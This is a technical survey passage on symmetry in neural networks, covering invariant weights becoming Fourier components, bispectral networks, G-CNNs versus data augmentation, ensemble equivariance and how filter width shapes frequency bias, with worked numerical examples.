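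4. Four shifts bring the weights back to where they started, so c⁴ = 1. This leaves 1, i, −1 and −i.
5. Each weight is c times the one before it, so w = w[0]·(1, c, c², c³).

The four possible values of c give the four frequencies of the ring. With c = i, for example, the weights (1, i, −1, −i) turn the input (4, 1, 0, 1) into 4 and the shifted input (1, 4, 1, 0) into 4i, and both have squared size 16. The weights (2, 0, 2, 0) mix two frequencies, and with them the same shift changes the squared size from 64 to 16.

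### What the general theorem requires

For an arbitrary finite group, Marchetti and colleagues allow a neuron's weights to be matrices, with one matrix W(g) for each group element g. The neuron maps an input x to the matrix W(x) = Σ x[g] W(g). They prove that W(g) = A ρ(g)†, where ρ is an irrep and A is a fixed matrix. On the ring, A is the single number w[0].

The main premise is a property that Marchetti and colleagues call unitary symmetries. Under this premise, if two settings of the weights compute the same function and give each neuron's weights the same total size, then each neuron's weights in one setting must equal a unitary matrix times its weights in the other. For a neuron with ordinary complex weights, that matrix is a phase. Steps 2 and 3 above prove the premise for |w·x|².

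The theorem also assumes surjectivity, meaning W(x) can take every possible matrix value as x varies. For a neuron with ordinary complex weights, this only requires that at least one weight is nonzero. For larger neurons, it rules out combining several irreps in one neuron. A 2×2 neuron on the ring could have frequency 0 in one diagonal entry and frequency 1 in the other, and the squared sizes of both would be invariant. But the off-diagonal entries of W(x) would always be zero, so W would not be surjective.

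Complex weights matter because invariance allows a cyclic shift to multiply a real weight vector only by 1 or −1. A single real neuron that outputs (w·x)² can therefore be invariant only if its weights are proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1) or (1, −1, 1, −1). The other two frequencies require a pair of real neurons, with weights such as (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The sum of their outputs is invariant, although neither output is invariant by itself. Marchetti and colleagues leave a real-weight version of the theory to future work.

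If the weights are also orthonormal (up to a common scale), no two neurons can use the same irrep, and every irrep has to appear. The layer then computes the whole group Fourier transform, apart from a fixed matrix at each neuron. Without orthonormality, every neuron on the ring could have the weights (1, 1, 1, 1), and the network would still be invariant.

This simplicity differs from that of linear convolutional networks, where the function as a whole uses few frequencies. Here each neuron uses one frequency, but an orthonormal layer uses all of them, and the network's output can depend on all of them. The theorem does not determine which irrep a particular neuron will have. Levine contrasts this theorem, which guarantees the structure, with networks trained on group composition, where researchers found irreps by inspection and learn only after training which ones it selected.

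The theorem constrains the weights more when the group is larger relative to the input. Quarter turns divide the pixels of a 16-by-16 image into 64 sets of four, and each turn moves pixels only within their set. An invariant neuron must use the same frequency on every set, but its amplitude and phase can differ between sets. This leaves 64 free complex numbers instead of 256, so even a neuron with a single frequency may need a long description.

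Several kinds of model meet the premises. A single neuron σ(w·x) meets them if, near zero, σ equals σ(0) only at zero itself. The squared absolute value satisfies this condition, but an ordinary ReLU doesn't, because it outputs zero for all negative numbers. For deep networks, the theorem covers only the first layer, whose weights must be complex and orthonormal. The later layers must act linearly on signals close to those produced by a zero input, with a different nonzero coefficient for each first-layer neuron. Marchetti and colleagues do not know whether attention mechanisms fit the framework. They also note that trained networks often contain localised waves, such as Gabor filters, which the theory does not cover.

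### Learning an unknown group

The theorem came from an experiment by Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues (2022). In *Bispectral Neural Networks*, they trained networks whose weights became Fourier components, and suggested that the mathematics of invariants probably guaranteed this. Two of them, Sanborn and Hillar, later worked on the proof with Marchetti.

Their network is based on the bispectrum, which improves on a simpler invariant called the power spectrum. The power spectrum lists the squared sizes of the Fourier coefficients. It is invariant to shifts, but it discards more than the position of the signal. For example, (4, 1, 0, 1) and (3, 2, −1, 2) both have the power spectrum (9, 4, 1, 4), although neither is a shift of the other. The bispectrum instead consists of the triple products

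B[j, k] = x̂[j] · x̂[k] · x̂[j+k]*,

where * marks the complex conjugate and j+k wraps around the ring. A shift multiplies the three factors by phases that cancel. For j = k = 1, the product is 4 for the first signal and −4 for the second, so the bispectrum tells them apart. If none of a signal's Fourier coefficients is zero, the bispectrum determines the signal up to a shift.

A bispectral network has one trainable layer of complex weights, followed by fixed triple products. These products require the row of weights for frequency j+k, which Sanborn and colleagues obtain by multiplying rows j and k entry by entry. For instance, multiplying (1, i, −1, −i) by itself in this way gives (1, −1, 1, −1), which is frequency 2. The same construction works for every finite commutative group, so nobody has to specify the group.

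The training data contains examples and transformed copies of them. The labels show which items come from the same example, but not which transformation relates them. The objective penalises differences between the network's outputs for items from the same example. A second term penalises the error in reconstructing the input from the first layer, which keeps the network from giving every input the same output. This term and the rescaling of each weight row to unit length after every step together push the weights towards orthonormality.

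Sanborn and colleagues first trained the network on 100 patches of natural images, each 16 by 16 pixels. When the copies were cyclic translations, the rows became two-dimensional waves, which are the irreps of that group. When the copies were rotations, the filters resembled disk harmonics, waves that run around a circle. Both networks were also invariant on handwritten digits, which were not in their training data.

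The learned invariant also discarded little besides rotation. Sanborn and colleagues took random images and adjusted them until the rotation network gave them the same output as a chosen digit. Every image ended up as a rotated copy of that digit. The same procedure on E2CNN, a network with rotation equivariance built in, produced many noisy or unrelated images. E2CNN still classified rotated digits slightly more accurately, at 99.3% against 98.1% for the bispectral network followed by a small classifier.

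The weights can also reveal the group. Multiplying two rows entry by entry gives another row, and recording the result for every pair produces a multiplication table. For commutative groups, this table matches the group's own table up to relabelling. Sanborn and colleagues tested the method on all three commutative groups with eight elements, using 100 random signals and their transformed copies for each, and recovered all three tables exactly. This is good evidence that the network learned the group from the data, since the architecture was the same for all three.

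Marchetti and colleagues extended the experiment to a non-commutative group. Their network uses squared sizes instead of triple products, and its objective penalises both differing outputs and weights that are not orthonormal. They trained it with Adam, which has a different implicit bias from gradient descent. They recovered the correct multiplication tables for the cyclic group of order six, for a product of three groups of order two, and for the six symmetries of a triangle. They then added random noise to one item in each training pair and trained the network 20 times at each noise level. Most runs succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of up to about 0.5, compared with 1 for the signal. Beyond a critical level, the success rate quickly dropped to zero.

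The triangle result is less of a discovery than it may seem, because the architecture already determined the group. The number and sizes of the network's neurons matched the group's irreps, which are enough to distinguish the only two groups of order six. One has six irreps of dimension 1, and the other has two of dimension 1 and one of dimension 2. Training still had to find weights that produced a consistent table.

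In both sets of experiments, the researchers chose complex weights and encouraged orthonormality. The results show that training can find the solution the theorem describes when the network and objective suit it, but not that networks in ordinary use meet the theorem's premises.

### Nearly invariant networks

Trained networks are rarely exactly invariant, so Marchetti and colleagues also prove an approximate result. It guarantees the correct multiplication table if the weights are close enough to orthonormal and the output changes little enough under every transformation. But the individual weights may still differ somewhat from exact Fourier components.

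The result allows only a small departure from exact invariance. If the weights are exactly orthonormal up to scale, the change in output must be small enough to ensure that each neuron's transformed weights lie within 0.71/(√|G| + 1) of a unitary multiple of the original weights, where |G| is the size of the group. For a commutative group of six elements, this distance is 0.21, compared with a length of 2.45 for each neuron's weight vector. If the neurons output |w·x|², a second bound in the paper then limits the variation in output to about 0.7% of its maximum. For a commutative group of a thousand elements, the limit is about half a millionth of the maximum.

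These conditions are sufficient, but recovery could work even when they are far from being met. The noise experiment does not test them directly, because it added noise to the training data and did not measure how far the trained network was from invariance. Noise in many separate pairs can average out and leave a nearly invariant network.

### Tied filters followed by pooling

Invariant networks are usually built differently. A G-CNN typically stays equivariant from layer to layer and becomes invariant only at the end, as *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (2024) describes. The last step is usually a pooling layer, which, according to *bispectrum* (2026), discards information that a complete invariant would keep.

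On the ring, such a network applies one filter w at all four positions, passes each result through a nonlinearity σ and sums the four results. Shifting the input only changes their order, so the sum stays the same. This is true for every filter, including (1, 0, 0, 0), which contains all four frequencies, and arbitrary ones such as (5, 2, 0, 1). Invariance therefore does not constrain w.

The theorem does not apply because this network lacks unitary symmetries. Shifting the filter by one place leaves the network's function unchanged, but the shifted filter is usually not the original multiplied by a phase. The theorem would still not apply if the weights were complex.

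The theorem for deep networks excludes this case by requiring a different coefficient for each neuron. For example, a network can square the outputs of four neurons with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). With equal coefficients, it computes the sum of squares, which is 18 for (4, 1, 0, 1) and all its shifts. With the coefficients 1, 2, 3 and 4, it outputs 22 for (4, 1, 0, 1) but 36 for its shift (1, 4, 1, 0). Orthonormal neurons with these unequal coefficients give an invariant output only if their weights are the four Fourier components. Marchetti and colleagues note that almost any choice of coefficients meets the theorem's requirement. But equal-weight pooling violates it by design, so the theorem excludes the standard G-CNN.

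Symmetry also constrains networks with real weights and ReLUs, but in a different way. In *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks*, Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022) classify every invariant network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, for any finite group of orthogonal matrices. They first merge redundant neurons, and do not assume any weight sharing. Each such network is a sum of basic networks. In each basic network, the weight vectors are transformed copies of a single template, and the output weights are equal. (Some copies can have their sign reversed, in which case a linear term compensates.) Invariance therefore forces these networks to use weight sharing and pooling, but if all the copies are different, the template can be almost any vector.

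Trained image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) trained VGG11, a standard convolutional network, on small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset, with a penalty for changing its output when an image was flipped left to right. Its 64 first-layer filters came very close to a structure in which each filter is either symmetric or has a mirrored twin. The flip group has two elements, and its irreps correspond to symmetric and antisymmetric filters, but a filter with a distinct mirrored twin is usually neither. The sum and difference of the twins would be Fourier components, but replacing the twins with them would generally change the function, because the ReLU acts on each filter separately.

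### Symmetry layer by layer

The phases in Marchetti and colleagues' theorem and the tied copies in Agrawal and Ostrowski's come from the same argument. If a network is invariant, transforming its first-layer weights leaves its function unchanged. The constraint this puts on the weights depends on which weight changes can preserve a function. If a neuron's weights can change only by a phase, the neuron must contain a single frequency. If the neurons can only be permuted, the layer must contain transformed copies of the same filters.

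*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to deep networks and to equivariant outputs. It assumes that the parameters are identifiable, meaning that any two settings that compute the same function differ only by built-in symmetries of the hidden layers, such as reordering neurons. An equivariant function is unchanged if we transform its input and undo the corresponding transformation of its output. We can absorb these two operations into the weights of the first and last layers, which gives new weights that compute the same function. Because the parameters are identifiable, the new weights differ from the old ones only by a symmetry of each hidden layer. These symmetries combine in the same way as the original transformations, so every layer is equivariant.

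Some networks have equivariant layers only after their weights are adjusted. In one of the paper's examples, a network has two inputs and two hidden neurons with weights (1, 1) and (2, 3). The output multiplies the first neuron by −2 and the second by 0, so the network computes −2σ(x₁ + x₂). Swapping the inputs does not change this function, but the second neuron's unequal weights prevent the hidden layer from being equivariant. Setting those weights to zero makes both layers equivariant without changing what the network computes. In general, the result describes an equivalent set of weights, not necessarily the original ones, because neurons that do not affect the output can have any weights.

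Mathematicians have proved the necessary identifiability for networks with tanh, a family of sigmoid-like nonlinearities, and power activations of sufficiently high degree. The problem remains open for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which lets a pair of neurons pass a signal through a layer unchanged.

Experiments by Shahverdi and colleagues suggest that this loophole matters in practice. They trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR10 with a loss that encouraged equivariance to left-right mirroring. For each layer, they then looked for the linear map that best predicted the response to a mirrored image from the response to the original. The table gives the median relative error of these predictions. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that satisfies the same identity.

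| Network | After the first nonlinearity | After the second linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, tanh | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Autoencoder, GELU | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Classifier, tanh | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| Classifier, GELU | 0.19 | 0.064 |

The difference is largest in the autoencoders, which have to reproduce their input. After the first nonlinearity, the GELU version's error is about fourteen times the tanh version's. The GELU version's first layer contains many filters paired with their negatives, as the identity requires. Passing a signal through this way takes two linear layers, which explains why the error falls sharply after the second.

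The theorem implies that if an unconstrained network's behaviour is equivariant and its parameters are identifiable, its active neurons can be sorted into sets whose members trade places when the input transforms, sometimes with a change of sign. Someone interpreting the weights then needs to understand only one neuron from each set. For the eight symmetries of the square, this can reduce the number of filters to study by up to a factor of eight, though the remaining filters may still be complicated. The theorem adds nothing for a G-CNN, because its neurons are already arranged this way by design.

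The theorem also assumes that the network is already equivariant. Shahverdi and colleagues say that it does not explain how training finds such a network or which arrangement of hidden neurons will emerge. Bökman and Kahl conjecture that stochastic gradient descent usually brings convolutional networks close to a G-CNN when the data have the symmetry. Even if they are right, that would explain why the network contains copies of a filter, but not why it learns that particular filter. When a G-CNN with pooling learns a filter with few frequencies, something other than its invariance must be responsible.

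## An invariant network learns what augmented data would teach

The diagnosis of a tissue sample does not depend on the orientation of the microscope slide. An engineer can build this symmetry into a network by tying its weights, or can train an ordinary network with data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of every example to the training set. If both methods produce the same function, its simplicity comes from the symmetry and not from the tied weights. Chen and Zhu proved that both methods do produce the same function for certain linear networks.

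### Linear networks that are invariant throughout

Chen and Zhu's theorem concerns steerable networks. To build one, an engineer chooses how the numbers in each layer should transform when the input transforms, then computes a set of linear maps between neighbouring layers that are consistent with those choices. Each layer is a weighted sum of these maps, and training changes only the weights, so the network always stays equivariant. A G-CNN is the special case in which every hidden layer holds signals on the group. In Chen and Zhu's setting, the network outputs a single number that stays the same when the input transforms, so the whole network is invariant.

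An invariant linear network gives the same output for every transformed copy of an input x, and therefore for the average of those copies, x̄. Its output has the form x̄·(W₁m), where W₁ contains the first layer's weights and the vector m depends only on the later layers. Chen and Zhu assume that the first layer has the G-CNN form, which lets the network represent every invariant linear classifier.

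When an invariant network is trained with the exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps, its end-to-end predictor β converges in direction, provided the loss falls below 1 at some point. A loss below 1 means that the network classifies every training example correctly. If the transformations are unitary, meaning that they preserve lengths, the limit is the direction of the invariant classifier with the largest margin, which is the shortest invariant β with yₙ β·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example.

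The Euclidean length is plausible here because of how the weights produce γ = W₁m. For a given m, the smallest sum of squared weights in W₁ that produces γ is ‖γ‖²/‖m‖², which depends only on the length of γ. In the linear convolutional networks with a free last layer, by contrast, each frequency had its own product of coefficients.

A fully connected network trained on augmented data reaches the same β. It converges to the unique shortest vector that satisfies the constraints for all the augmented copies. Transforming that vector produces another solution of equal length, because the transformation only reorders the augmented examples. The two solutions must therefore be identical, so β is invariant. For an invariant β, the constraints for the copies repeat those for the originals, so this is the same problem that the steerable network solves.

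### Four numbers and a swap

Suppose the symmetry swaps coordinate 1 with 2 and coordinate 3 with 4, and the only training example is (3, 1, 2, 0), with label +1. Its swapped copy is (1, 3, 0, 2), and the average of the two is (2, 2, 1, 1).

| Network | Training data | Direction of β | Output on (3, 1, 2, 0) | Output on (1, 3, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | Original | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
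| Fully connected | Augmented | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Fully connected | Original | (3, 1, 2, 0) | 1 | 0.43 |

Without augmentation, the fully connected network still labels the swapped copy correctly, but it is not invariant to the swap. It gives (2, −3, 0, 0) a positive label and the swapped input (−3, 2, 0, 0) a negative one. The other two networks label both inputs negative.

Chen and Zhu also show that, on the augmented data, the steerable network's margin is never smaller than that of a fully connected network trained on the original data. In the example, the margins are 3.16 and 1.60. Chen and Zhu then derive an upper bound on the error rate for new inputs. Its main term is proportional to the length of the longest averaged input, whereas the usual bound for a fully connected network uses the longest input before averaging. If the only possible inputs were (3, 1, 2, 0) and its copy,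 these lengths would be 3.16 and 3.74, so the main term would be about 15% smaller. The improvement depends on how much averaging shortens the inputs, so a larger group does not necessarily give a better bound. The network trained on augmented data learns the same classifier, so it gets the same benefit.

### What invariance removes and what it leaves

The swap and the identity form a group with two irreps. One corresponds to the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄, which the swap leaves unchanged, and the other to the differences x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄, which change sign. In the training example, the sums are 4 and 2, and both differences are 2. Invariance removes the differences from the classifier and leaves both sums, in the same 2:1 proportion as in the data.

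A preference for sparsity would have favoured the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), which is also invariant and classifies the example correctly but uses only the stronger sum. Neither network ends there. The theorem suggests, although Chen and Zhu do not state this, that invariance removes whole Fourier components, but that among those that remain, training favours small Euclidean length rather than sparsity. For a 16-by-16 image and quarter turns, for example, training will generally use all 64 free numbers that invariance leaves.

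The hidden filters may look even less orderly than the function. In Chen and Zhu's formula for a linear G-CNN, a hidden filter between two channels affects the output only through the sum of its entries over the group, so gradient descent changes all the entries by the same amount. This sum is one Fourier component of the filter. The others keep their random starting values, although they become negligible relative to the sum as it grows.

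The inputs that Lawrence and colleagues study are functions on the group itself, and the group can move any entry of such an input to any position. An invariant linear classifier could therefore use only the input's average, as on the ring, and training would have no frequencies to choose between. Lawrence and colleagues avoid this by leaving the last layer free, but Chen and Zhu object that the resulting classifiers are not invariant and cannot explain why G-CNNs generalise well on symmetric tasks.

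Lawrence and colleagues defend the free last layer by noting that many practical G-CNNs are built similarly, including a well-known network for spherical images that ends in a fully connected layer. The objection does not affect their theorem, but it limits what the theorem can explain. A linear network on the ring can learn the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) only if the labels do not share the symmetry. If that pattern and its shift by one place were both labeled +1, no linear classifier could get both right, since one is the negative of the other.

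### Limits of the equivalence in linear networks

The equivalence can fail when a transformation changes lengths. Chen and Zhu's counterexample uses a transformation that sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁, 2x₁ + x₂). Applying it twice restores the input, so it is a valid symmetry, but it sends the training example (1, 2) to the longer vector (−1, 4). The steerable network converges to the direction (1, 1), which gives both vectors the same output. The fully connected network trained on both vectors converges to (1, 2), which gives them outputs in the ratio 5 to 7. Replacing the ordinary inner product with one adapted to the group restores the equivalence.

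Shifts and quarter turns of an image permute its pixels, which preserves lengths, so they cause no such problem. Rotations by other angles require interpolation between pixels, so they satisfy the condition only approximately.

Even in the unitary case, the theorem describes only the limit of training, and convergence can be extremely slow, as in Soudry and colleagues' theorem. The fully connected network may therefore still be some way from invariance when training stops, whereas the steerable network is invariant from the start.

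Duan and Montúfar (2025) established a similar equivalence for squared error in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*. Their networks have several outputs and a narrow hidden layer, which limits the rank of the end-to-end matrix. For cyclic groups that act unitarily, built-in invariance and full augmentation have the same global optimum. Their other critical points, where the gradient is also zero, are the same too, and all are saddles. A third method, which penalises departures from invariance, reaches that optimum only as the penalty becomes infinitely strong. In all three cases the low rank comes from the narrow layer, so it is not evidence of a training bias.

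Duan and Montúfar tested this on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, and trained the augmented network on all four quarter turns of each. Such a network is invariant if it gives equal weight to any four pixels that the turns exchange. These weights converged to nearly equal values, but the non-invariant part of the network grew before shrinking towards zero, so the augmented network took a different path to the common endpoint. Duan and Montúfar note that the optima generally differ for other losses or more complicated function classes. In experiments with nonlinear two-layer networks, augmentation and built-in invariance reached similar losses, although more expressive networks had more difficulty learning the invariance from data.

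### One nonlinear network at a time

Augmentation makes no difference to an equivariant network, linear or not, because an invariant loss is the same for an example and its transformed copy. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) uses this fact to prove that gradient descent finds the same solution on the original and the fully augmented data. Any difference between the two methods must therefore come from the unconstrained network.

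*Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) compares two ways of training a network. One restricts the weights to settings that make the layers equivariant, which we can call symmetric settings. The other uses augmented data and allows the weights to leave those settings. The paper's main condition on the architecture is that averaging the weights of any permitted network over the group must produce another permitted network. Fully connected networks satisfy this condition. For quarter turns, convolutional networks with square or cross-shaped filters also satisfy it, but those with a lopsided filter shape do not, because rotated copies of the filter don't fit the shape.

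Under this condition, both kinds of training have the same stationary points among the symmetric settings. With a suitable parameterization, a network trained on augmented data also keeps symmetric settings throughout training if it starts with them. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) extends this second result to networks that learn probability distributions over their weights. It also notes that the result holds when the data have a symmetry that nobody has identified.

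Ordinary training starts from random weights, however, so what matters is whether small departures from symmetry shrink or grow. Nordenfors and colleagues prove that a symmetric solution can be strictly stable for the equivariant network and unstable for the augmented one, but not the reverse. The smallest version of their counterexample has two inputs that the symmetry swaps, and a network that outputs e^(λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂). The examples (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label −1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label +1. These data already contain every swapped copy. If the loss is minus the label times the output, its average is

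½[cosh(λ₁ + λ₂) − cosh(λ₁ − λ₂)],

where cosh t = (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2 is smallest at t = 0. The equivariant network must have λ₁ = λ₂, so training takes both weights to zero and the output to 1 for every input. In the unconstrained network, the slightest difference between the weights lowers the loss, and training makes it grow. The network becomes steadily less invariant although its data are perfectly symmetric. This loss is artificial, since it has no lower bound, but the example shows that symmetric data do not guarantee a symmetric network.

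Nordenfors and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST with built-in invariance to quarter turns, then removed the constraint and continued training on augmented data. With cross-shaped filters and a suitable parameterization, the weights moved only about 10⁻⁷ away from the symmetric settings in 50 passes of full-batch gradient descent. Training on random batches of 100 images moved them about 5 × 10⁻³ within 50 steps, and training on single images made them drift far from the symmetric settings. Near those settings, the equivalence still holds approximately. If the non-symmetric part of the weights has size ε, the symmetric part follows the equivariant network's training up to an error of order ε².

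Trained networks generally learn only part of the symmetry. *SEIS* (2026) introduces scores for equivariance and invariance in a network's internal layers. In an image classifier, augmentation with affine transformations (which include rotation and scaling) raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41. Networks can also learn symmetry from data without deliberate augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) reports that convolutional networks trained to sharpen coarse images of turbulent flow had lower equivariance error when they were trained on more examples, with or without rotated copies. The effect was weaker near a wall, which gives the flow a preferred direction.

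### Averages over many networks

Averaging the outputs of many networks trained from different random weights restores a weaker form of the equivalence. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that the average over all random starts is exactly equivariant if the networks are infinitely wide and the data is fully augmented. This holds throughout training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, even though the individual networks are not equivariant.

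In one test, they trained fully connected networks to predict the energy of a small magnetic lattice, which stays the same when the lattice is rotated by a quarter turn. On inputs unlike the training data, predictions varied under rotation by 82% of a typical energy for single networks and by about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks. They also trained classifiers on images of clothing and tested them on rotated handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of rotations, including rotation by 0°, that left the predicted class unchanged.

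| Rotations in the group | Augmented network | Average of 100 augmented networks | E2CNN (equivariant by design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.41 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 6.73 | 7.72 | 7.71 |
| 16 | 12.77 | 15.24 | 15.08 |

Interpolation between pixels slightly breaks E2CNN's equivariance for the larger groups, which is why the ensemble can match it.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves the result for networks of any width, not just infinitely wide ones, and also for training on randomly augmented batches. The proof requires that initial weights be as likely as their transformed copies, which Gaussian weights can satisfy, and that every transformed copy of a permitted network also be permitted. Augmented training treats a network and its transformed copy alike, so their departures from equivariance cancel in the ensemble's average.

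An equivariant average can differ from the function a given equivariant network learns, as the exponential example shows. Suppose one run stops at the weights (1, −1) and another at (−1, 1). Their average output is cosh(x₁ − x₂), which is invariant under the swap. It separates the classes because it equals 3.76 on the two examples labeled +1 and 1 on the other two, whereas the equivariant network with one neuron outputs 1 on all four.

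A G-CNN with the filter (1, −1), its swapped copy and a pooling layer would compute this average. The filter computes only the difference x₁ − x₂, which an invariant linear classifier cannot use. An invariant nonlinear network can therefore use components that change under the symmetry, and its training could in principle favour some of them over others, so the inference from Chen and Zhu's theorem does not extend to such networks.

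Misof, Kessel and Gerken (2024) showed in *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* that, at infinite width, an ensemble of fully connected networks trained on augmented data has the same average output as an ensemble of matching G-CNNs with pooling trained on the original data. With squared error and small steps, this holds for every input and throughout training. The same relation holds between ordinary convolutional networks trained on rotated images and G-CNNs for shifts and rotations together. In tests on MNIST with networks of ordinary width, the outputs of the two ensembles became closer as more networks were added to each.

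This is the strongest equivalence known for nonlinear networks, but it applies where we would not expect sparsity from either method. At infinite width, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one input changes the output on another, stays fixed during training. With squared error, the average prediction then converges to the function that fits the data with the smallest squared norm, as defined by that kernel. Such a norm can penalise some frequencies more than others, but it does not tend to set weak ones to zero. Yun and colleagues found a similar lack of sparsity in linear convolutional networks with very large initial weights. It is still an open question whether augmented networks and G-CNNs agree when training starts from small weights, where a preference for few frequencies can appear.

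## Which design choice creates the bias?

The linear networks in which gradient descent provably favours few frequencies have full-width kernels, but the filters in most practical networks cover only a few pixels. Convolution combines several design choices, including filter width, the number of channels, locality (each neuron receives only a small patch of the input) and weight sharing. Of these, only weight sharing makes a layer equivariant. If a bias disappears when the filter width changes but the weights are still shared, equivariance alone cannot be the cause.

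Researchers train locally connected networks to distinguish the effects of locality from those of weight sharing. These networks use the same input patches as a convolutional network but have separate weights at every position, so they are generally not equivariant.

### Filter width

Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculated how filter width changes the functions that small weights favour. Their networks have one convolutional layer and a last layer with free weights. Because gradient descent favours small weights, the least total squared weight that produces an end-to-end predictor β acts as a penalty on β. For an input with D positions, the penalty is:

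- 2√D·‖β‖ for filters of width 1
- 2√D·√(Σ |β̂[d]|² / (1 + α cos(2πd/D))) for filters of width 2, with α chosen between −1 and 1 to make the result as small as possible
- 2Σ|β̂[d]| for full-width filters.

A filter of width 1 multiplies the whole signal by one number. This commutes with every shift and uses the same weight everywhere, so the layer is exactly equivariant. But the penalty at this width is the ordinary Euclidean length, which does not favour sparse solutions, and small weights favour the same β as in a fully connected network. Equivariance and weight sharing are therefore not enough to produce sparsity in frequency.

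For width 2, the penalty varies by frequency band. A filter with weights u₀ and u₁ passes frequency d with a power proportional to 1 + α cos(2πd/D), where α = 2u₀u₁/(u₀² + u₁²). If the two weights are equal, α is 1 and the filter averages neighbours, which lets low frequencies through. If they are opposite, α is −1 and the filter takes differences, which lets high frequencies through. A frequency that the filter passes strongly needs little weight in the last layer, so its penalty is small. Since the cosine changes gradually, neighbouring frequencies have similar penalties, and no choice of filter weights makes the penalty small for only one of them.

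The earlier example with x = (4, 1, 0, 1) shows the transition. For each filter width, the table describes the β that has the smallest penalty among those that output 1 on x. The last three columns give the sizes of its Fourier coefficients relative to the coefficient at frequency 0.

| Filter width | Penalty | Frequency 0 | Frequencies 1 and 3 | Frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
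| 2 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With width 2, the best filter averages neighbouring numbers in x, because they are mostly similar. Averaging removes the alternating pattern but only reduces frequencies 1 and 3. Yun and colleagues had already shown that a width-2 network trained on a single example ends at a low-pass or a high-pass filter, depending on the example.

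There is no simple formula for widths between 2 and D, but Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the penalty is always a norm and that a computer can calculate it efficiently. The penalty for width K is at most the penalty for width 1 and at least 1/√K times as large. A filter with nine weights on a signal of 784 positions therefore has a penalty within a factor of three of the Euclidean penalty for width 1, but can exceed the full-width penalty by a factor of about nine. So small filters on large inputs behave more like a fully connected network than like the networks in the full-width theorem.

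If β repeats a pattern whose length divides the filter width, however, the penalty is again proportional to Σ|β̂[d]|. On the ring of four, training a network with filters of width 2 therefore favors sparse Fourier coefficients among functions of the form (a, b, a, b), which are the functions that don't change when the input is shifted by two places.

### Extra channels

Practical layers apply many filters in parallel. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when the input has a single channel, as a greyscale image does, the extra filters do not change the minimum weight norm needed to represent a function.

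With the filters fixed, the smallest total squared weight the last layer needs to represent a function depends only on the filters' combined power, which is the sum of their squared Fourier coefficients at each frequency. The proof shows that a single filter, no wider than the originals, can always match their combined power and so replace them. For example, (1, 4) can replace the pair (2, 2) and (3, 0). At frequency 0, a filter's coefficient is proportional to the sum of its weights, and 5² = 4² + 3². At the frequency of the alternating pattern, it is proportional to their difference, and 3² = 0² + 3². The powers match at all other frequencies too. The filters' total squared weight is 17 in both cases, so the second filter adds parameters without reducing the total squared weight needed to represent any function.

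The bias changes when the input has several channels, such as the three in a colour image. With small filters, a single output channel may not be able to represent every linear function. If there are enough output channels, filters of width 1 penalise the sum of the singular values of β when it is arranged as a table of positions by colours, and this penalty favours a low-rank table. Full-width filters penalise the combined size of the three colour coefficients at each frequency, so training tends to drop a frequency from all three colours at once. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the number of output channels stops affecting the penalty once it reaches the number of input channels times the filter width. They conjecture that having as many output channels as input channels is enough.

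The conjecture was tested by training two-layer networks with stochastic gradient descent to separate two classes of images. On 128 handwritten digits from MNIST, linear networks with one, two, four and eight channels ended with nearly the same total squared weight, and their predictors looked nearly the same. On 512 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the total varied when there were fewer than three output channels and stopped changing beyond that, as the conjecture predicts.

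Networks with ReLUs behaved similarly on MNIST. After rescaling, their total squared weight was about 10.6 with 1-by-1 filters, 4.9 with 3-by-3 filters and 3.9 with 8-by-8 filters. Increasing the number of channels from one to eight changed these figures by at most about 1%, so filter width had a much larger effect on the totals than the number of channels. Networks with equal totals may still compute different functions, and the theorem that links gradient descent to the penalty guarantees only a stationary point.

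### Small filters and high frequencies

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) uses filter width to explain why adversarial perturbations for convolutional networks tend to contain high frequencies, meaning fine detail. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small to notice, that makes a network misclassify it.

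Their explanation is that the uncertainty principle makes it hard for a network with small filters to use only a few low frequencies. The end-to-end predictor then contains more fine detail, and so do the perturbations that change its output. However, the uncertainty principle only implies that a small filter spreads over many frequencies, not that it favors high ones. The width-2 filter in the example above removed the highest frequency. The predictor also depends on the free last layer, which can suppress whatever the filters let through. The evidence for a high-frequency bias is therefore mainly experimental.

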